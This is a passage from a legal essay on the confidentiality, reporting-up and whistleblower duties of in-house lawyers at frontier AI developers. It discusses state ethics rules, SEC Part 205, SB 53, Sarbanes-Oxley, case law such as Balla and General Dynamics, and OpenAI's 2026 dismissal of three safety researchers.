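Washington's rule matters most in practice because Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters there. A Washington lawyer who knew that a customer was using a Microsoft model to grow a pathogen would have to disclose it if nothing else would prevent the resulting deaths. Vermont also requires disclosure, and its rule on reporting up within the company extends to danger to third parties.

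California's rule is narrower because it requires a criminal act. Launching the model in breach of SB 53 exposes the company to a civil penalty but is not in itself a crime. An attacker who used the model to make a weapon would commit a crime, however, and the rule does not require the criminal to be the client. A California lawyer could therefore argue that she is preventing the attacker's crime. That argument is good if she knows of a particular customer who poses this threat, but weak if she fears only that someone will eventually misuse the model. Before disclosing, she must, where reasonable, try to persuade the company to prevent the harm and tell it that she can disclose or has decided to.

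California also has no equivalent of Model Rule 1.13(c). Its own Rule 1.13 forbids a lawyer to reveal confidential information while reporting up. If the board insists on breaking the law, the lawyer can keep pressing it or resign. So state rules would not allow most in-house lawyers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to disclose confidential information outside the company just because the board decided to launch in breach of the framework.

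A lawyer licensed in two states may first need to work out which state's rules apply, which usually depends on where she acts or where her conduct has its main effect. She should get her own lawyer before deciding whether to disclose. The model rule lets her reveal what is necessary to get advice about her professional duties, but California has no matching written exception, so a lawyer there would be wise to ask hypothetically.

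### What a lawyer may tell the SEC

Part 205 adds a permission for lawyers who practise before the SEC for an issuer. Without the company's consent, they may give the Commission confidential information that they reasonably believe is necessary to do any of the following:

- prevent a material violation by the issuer that is likely to cause substantial financial injury to the issuer or investors
- prevent the issuer from committing perjury, or deceiving the Commission, in an SEC investigation or proceeding
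- rectify the consequences of a material violation that caused, or may cause, such injury and in which the company used the lawyer's services

All three concern money or the integrity of SEC proceedings. If counsel drafted a prospectus that promised biology safeguards, and the board then launches without them, she may have grounds to tell the Commission that investors are relying on a false statement. She could not use this permission to report a lawful launch that endangered thousands of people. It also allows disclosure only to the SEC, so it gives her no right to call a journalist or an outside safety group. According to PolicyRisk, the SEC itself expects information to reach the Commission only "in rare cases".

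This permission conflicts with California's rule, which has no exception for financial harm. The SEC says Part 205 prevails, and Part 205 itself protects a lawyer who complies with it in good faith from discipline under an inconsistent state standard. The Washington State Bar challenged the SEC's position in 2003 by advising its members not to make disclosures that the state's rules prohibited. The SEC's general counsel replied that the federal rule would override the state's rules. The state bar had a reasonable argument, since a lawyer who stays silent breaks neither rule. A California lawyer who discloses to the SEC could therefore spend years defending her licence, even if she eventually wins.

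### The proposal for noisy withdrawal

The SEC's original draft, from November 2002, would have required more. If substantial financial injury was likely, an outside lawyer who got no appropriate response after reporting a continuing or imminent violation would have had to resign and, within one business day, tell the SEC that she had withdrawn for "professional considerations". She would also have had to disown any filing she had helped prepare that might be misleading. An in-house lawyer would not have had to resign, but she would have had to tell the SEC within one business day that she intended to disown any such filing, and then disown it.

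Lawyers called this "noisy withdrawal". The notice would have contained no secrets, but the SEC would have known which company to question.

Many commenters objected that executives would stop confiding in lawyers who might have to signal a problem to the government. The lawyer could also be wrong, and her notice might start an investigation before anyone had checked her judgement. Others said the duty went beyond section 307 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which directed the SEC to require reports up to "the highest authority within the issuer" and did not mention reports to the SEC.

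Congress had given the SEC only 180 days to write its rules. In January 2003 the agency adopted the internal reporting duty and asked for more comments on noisy withdrawal. It also proposed an alternative in which the company, rather than the lawyer, would tell the SEC within two business days that a lawyer had withdrawn or given notice. The SEC never adopted either version.

The current rule allows securities counsel in the hypothetical case to notify the Commission if the conditions above are met, but does not require her to. The original draft would have required her to notify the Commission and disown any filing she had helped prepare that might be misleading, if the board's decision was likely to cause investors heavy losses.

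### Resignation

The model rules require a lawyer to withdraw if continuing would make her break the law or a professional rule. They also let her withdraw if the client insists on something she finds repugnant. An in-house lawyer can sometimes withdraw without leaving her job. If the board asks her to write an announcement that the company's AI model poses no biological risk, she must refuse, but she could still work on employment contracts if the company will keep her.

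A lawyer who resigns is still bound by confidentiality. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, describes how Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that some AI researchers thought their products might wipe out humanity. An Anthropic lawyer who resigned that day could have spoken about AI risk in general, but not about what she had learned in a client meeting about an unreleased model, unless an exception applied.

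A lawyer who reasonably believes that the company dismissed her for reporting up must take the steps she thinks necessary to tell its highest authority why she left. The same duty applies to a lawyer who resigns when the rule called for a report. This stops a chief legal officer from removing a persistent colleague before the directors hear from her. Part 205 similarly lets a dismissed lawyer notify the board. In many cases, though, a lawyer can do more about the launch by staying, because she can still read the next evaluation.

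### Laws against retaliation

#### SB 53

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". It protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with power to investigate or fix the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

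The definition does not exclude lawyers. It probably covers a product lawyer who decides whether incidents need reporting to the state, since assessing incidents is part of her job, but probably not a litigator on a copyright case. The product team's lawyer in the invented case falls between the two. She reviews a launch for compliance with the safety framework, so she could argue that she helps manage the risk, and the company could argue that the safety team does that and she only gives legal advice.

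Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments reduced how many people are eligible for protection and weakened safeguards critics had wanted. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* is more favourable and credits California with leading other governments, but it also says the law protects only "certain" whistleblowers.

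A covered employee who sues has to show that her report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This is hard to prove if the company has put nothing in writing.

SB 53 does not expressly suspend a lawyer's duty of confidentiality. An internal report does not conflict with that duty. However, a California lawyer who went to the attorney general might be protected from retaliation by her employer but not from discipline by the State Bar, unless the danger also fell within the state's confidentiality exception for criminal acts.

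#### Sarbanes-Oxley

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of companies that have registered securities or must file reports with the SEC. It protects them from retaliation for reporting what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud, certain other frauds or a breach of an SEC rule. A report to a supervisor counts. Employees must complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days, and can get back their jobs and lost pay. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that they do not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

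Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects Anthropic's lawyers now that the company's shares are publicly traded, but probably not OpenAI's. It covers reports of fraud rather than danger, so a lawyer who writes only that the model could help terrorists may have no protection. If she adds that the prospectus promises safeguards the company is about to abandon, she is reporting a possible fraud on investors and has a much better claim.

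#### The federal AI bill

Neither law does much for someone who discovers a danger that breaks no law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) traces this complaint to a June 2024 open letter in which 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected that ordinary whistleblower law protects only reports of illegality. The paper also describes how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to promise never to disparage the company. OpenAI relented after press coverage.

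The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress from Senator Chuck Grassley with three Democratic and two other Republican sponsors, would close part of the gap. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that an "AI violation" would include a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety, so the employee would not always have to identify a broken law. The bill would also protect independent contractors. According to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, it would cover people who report internally to a supervisor or a compliance programme, which is how an in-house lawyer would normally start.

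The bill would not clearly protect a lawyer who discloses information outside the company. The text from U.S. Congress bans retaliation for a "lawful act" of providing information, the same words used in Section 806. A company could argue that a lawyer who breaches confidentiality has not acted lawfully.

Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November.

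### Lawyers who sued after their dismissal

Clients have always been free to dismiss their lawyers, and courts long doubted that in-house lawyers could sue over being dismissed. In *Balla v. Gambro* (1991), the Illinois Supreme Court held that they generally could not.

Roger Balla was in-house counsel at Gambro, which distributed kidney dialysis equipment. In 1985 its German affiliate warned that a shipment of dialysers did not perform as their labels stated. Balla told the company's president to reject them because they broke federal regulations. The president refused the shipment but then accepted it, planning to sell it to a customer who bought only on price. When Balla found out, he said he would do whatever was necessary to stop the sale. The president dismissed him. The next day Balla told the Food and Drug Administration, which seized the dialysers.

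The court accepted that the machines could kill people but ruled against Balla. Illinois already required lawyers to disclose information to prevent death, so in the court's view the public was protected whether or not he could sue. The court also feared that employers would be less open with lawyers who might later sue them, and thought it unfair to make an employer pay for a lawyer's compliance with his own professional rules. The dissenting judge replied that lawyers, like other people, are less likely to do their duty if they could lose their jobs for it. He had the better argument, because the ruling leaves a lawyer who is fired for protecting others, as Illinois requires, without a claim against her employer.

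The Supreme Court of California took a different approach in *General Dynamics v. Superior Court* (1994). Andrew Rose, an in-house lawyer at General Dynamics for 14 years, claimed that the defence contractor dismissed him for investigating drug use among employees, for objecting when it failed to investigate the bugging of a security chief's office, and for advising that its pay practices might be illegal. The court held that an in-house lawyer can sue if his employer dismissed him for doing what a mandatory ethical rule required. He can also sue if another employee could do so in the same circumstances and a statute or ethical rule specifically permits the lawyer to depart from confidentiality. The judge should try measures such as sealing documents, but must dismiss the case if the lawyer still cannot prove it without revealing privileged information.

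This decision helps a California lawyer who is fired for telling the board about the biology launch. Rule 1.13(b) requires lawyers to report up when its elements are met, so her dismissal falls within the first category. If she had told a journalist, neither category would normally apply.

Two later cases arose under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Shawn and Lena Van Asdale were in-house lawyers at International Game Technology (IGT), a maker of slot machines. They suspected that a company IGT had bought had hidden evidence that a valuable patent was invalid, and that shareholders had approved the merger without knowing this. They raised their suspicions with the general counsel, who had come from the acquired company. Both soon lost their jobs. In *Van Asdale v. International Game Technology* (2009), a federal appeals court let them sue even though the case would involve confidential information,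 and held that they needed only a reasonable belief that fraud had occurred. A jury later found for them.

Sanford Wadler, general counsel of Bio-Rad Laboratories, told its audit committee in 2013 that he suspected employees in China of bribery. An outside law firm found no evidence of improper payments there, and the company dismissed him a few months later, saying he had performed badly and treated colleagues poorly. The chief executive produced a critical review of Wadler dated before the dismissal, but the computer file showed that he had created it afterwards. The trial judge let Wadler use privileged information, ruling that Part 205 overrode California's stricter confidentiality rules. In 2017 a jury awarded him about $11 million.

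On appeal, the court in *Wadler v. Bio-Rad Laboratories* (2019) left nearly $8 million of that in place under California law. It set aside the Sarbanes-Oxley verdict because section 806 protects reports about breaches of an SEC "rule or regulation", and the anti-bribery law is a statute. It rejected Wadler's claim under another federal law, the Dodd-Frank Act, because he had never reported to the SEC before he was fired. A lawyer who reports only a breach of SB 53 would have the same problem under section 806, since SB 53 is not an SEC rule either.

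### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, the date given in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack.

In September, according to Hindustan Times, OpenAI began investigating how a news site had learned about the design of its Astra model. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found disappearing messages in some of their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt is an outside researcher who had worked on METR's inquiry, and OpenAI suspected that he had received secrets about the design of its models. He denies leaking any to the press.

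OpenAI said the researchers had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In its full statement, in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described, and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

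The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes a post in which Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally that it dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. He added that "talking to METR was my job". *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ, 2026) reports that Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual". He says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning visible to humans. The researchers' letter, cited in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), says he had removed sensitive details before sharing material.

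Wang says OpenAI told her she was losing her job for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had asked nearly a year earlier for that access to end, and when she opened one sensitive message by mistake, she reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI had a real leak to investigate, and an employer cannot check what someone disclosed in messages that have disappeared. OpenAI also says it usually keeps employment matters private, which is a normal reason for giving few details. But Balesni invited the company to send its specific concerns directly to the three, who say they never received a written explanation. Both accounts could also be partly true, since an employer may enforce a confidentiality policy more strictly against people who have annoyed it.

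Twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October, asking what the three had shared and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that their letter also describes two employees who warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast. When California sued in November, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed the attack on an "internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times. These allegations about how OpenAI ran its tests make the researchers' complaint more plausible, but they don't address why the company dismissed the three.

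SB 53 might protect part of what the researchers did. Korbak and Balesni both worked on the Hugging Face investigation, so they could fairly argue that they were covered employees. Their warnings to managers would be protected if they had reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk posed a specific and substantial danger. Their conversations with METR and Greenblatt are harder to protect, because the law does not list outside research groups among the permitted recipients of a protected report.

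#### How a lawyer's position differs

A lawyer in Korbak's place would have had less freedom to talk. A researcher may share what company policy allows, so he can discuss a proposal with an outsider once his employer has approved it and he has removed the secrets. A lawyer needs the client's authority too, but her duty of confidentiality covers everything relating to the representation, whether or not the company calls it sensitive. If she breaches that duty, she can lose her licence as well as her job.

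Unlike the researchers, the lawyer is also subject to a professional rule that may require her to speak up inside the company. An executive who tells her to drop a reportable matter is asking her to break that rule. If he dismisses her for refusing, she may be able to sue under *General Dynamics*. Korbak could cite his job description, but no professional code that required him to raise his concerns with the board.

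An in-house lawyer may also handle such a dismissal for the company. If she knows that managers are removing a covered employee because of a protected report, she knows of a violation of SB 53. She may have to report it to a higher authority within the company if it is likely to cause the company substantial injury.

### Discipline for staying silent

Only the SEC can enforce Part 205, so investors cannot sue a lawyer for breaking it. The SEC can seek civil penalties, censure the lawyer or bar her from practising before it. *“Minimum Standards” for Lawyers Practicing Before the SEC* (Halper, Hogan and Magid, 2022) reports that by June 2022, almost nineteen years after the rule took effect, the SEC had never brought a case for failing to report up. The SEC does not seem to have brought one since.

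The SEC has used provisions other than Part 205 to punish general counsel for silence. In 2004 it settled with John Isselmann, former general counsel of Electro Scientific Industries, an equipment maker in Oregon. The SEC alleged that other executives had improved the company's results by cancelling retirement benefits owed to employees in Asia. Isselmann had received written advice from a Japanese lawyer that this was illegal, but did not pass it on to the audit committee or the auditors. He paid $50,000 without admitting or denying the allegations. The events took place in 2002, before Part 205 took effect.

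In January 2005 the SEC settled with Google and its general counsel, David Drummond. Google had granted employees more than $80 million in stock options without registering them or giving the employees the financial information the law required. According to the SEC, Drummond thought another exemption applied and advised the board that it could go on issuing options. He did not tell the directors that the company had passed the limit. Without admitting or denying the findings, he and Google agreed to an order against future violations.

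Google was a private company for most of that time. The case therefore matters to lawyers at OpenAI, because the SEC could take enforcement action against them for their part in a securities violation even while Part 205 does not apply to them. Drummond had advised the board on the transaction that broke the law, so a lawyer who only knew that a model was dangerous would be in a very different position.

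State bars can discipline a lawyer who ignores Rule 1.13(b), but they depend heavily on complaints. The people who know that a lawyer stayed silent are usually the executives who benefited, and they have no reason to complain. A colleague who wanted to complain would have to consider her own duty of confidentiality. A lawsuit by the company, or by whoever takes it over after a collapse, is probably a greater threat to the lawyer than a disciplinary hearing.

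### The argument over stronger enforcement

Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, said in March 2022 that the agency had left the mandate of section 307 "unfulfilled". She accused some securities lawyers of "goal-directed reasoning", meaning that they start from the answer executives want and work back to a legal justification. Lee thought competition for clients encouraged this, and that state bars lacked the money and securities expertise to stop it. As Halper and colleagues recount, she suggested several possible standards, including duties to investigate warning signs and keep records supporting legal advice. She also proposed that lawyers should not advise on materiality without understanding what reasonable investors think.

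Lee's main example was *Bandera Master Fund v. Boardwalk Pipeline* (2021), in which a Delaware judge found that outside lawyers had relied on unrealistic assumptions to give a client the opinion it wanted. Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the judgment against the client in 2022, largely because the partnership agreement protected the client when it relied on legal advice. That partly supports her point, since a client can escape liability by relying on advice and the lawyer may face no penalty for giving it.

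Halper and colleagues, lawyers at Cadwalader, defend the SEC's caution. They doubt that the agency can still write rules under section 307, because the Act's 180-day deadline passed in January 2003. This is their weaker argument, because courts often treat a statutory deadline as an order to act promptly rather than as the end of an agency's power, and the SEC kept asking for comments on noisy withdrawal after that date.

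The arguments about materiality are more persuasive. Judges disagree about what is material, so the SEC could easily punish a lawyer for an honest judgement that later looked wrong. The SEC would also struggle to assess legal advice without seeing privileged communications. If executives expected the government to read their lawyers' advice, some would stop asking for it, and their companies might break the law more often.

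At an AI developer, less candour could mean that nobody sends counsel the biology evaluation, which is a serious problem because she cannot report what she has never seen. But most of this objection concerns government review of legal *advice*, which Lee's broader standards would involve. The existing duty to report up is different, because a lawyer who tells the audit committee about an email has not disclosed it outside the client.

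The SEC could therefore start with lawyers who had clear evidence and told nobody. Isselmann's case shows how that might work, since he held written advice that the cancellation was illegal and the company's records showed what he did with it. A similar case at a listed developer would be a securities lawyer who reads the head of product's email about launching without safeguards and files it away. The SEC could punish her without having to question a difficult judgment about investors, and a lawyer who investigated carefully but reached the wrong answer would have little to fear.

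Enforcement would still leave large gaps. The SEC estimates, according to PolicyRisk, that only about 3% of issuers have or will set up a qualified legal compliance committee, the special reporting channel the rule offers. Part 205 also does not apply to private developers or to dangers that matter little to investors. State bars would have to act in those cases, and they could begin by publishing an ethics opinion on when counsel must report a dangerous model. This would help lawyers before a launch, years before any penalty would arrive.
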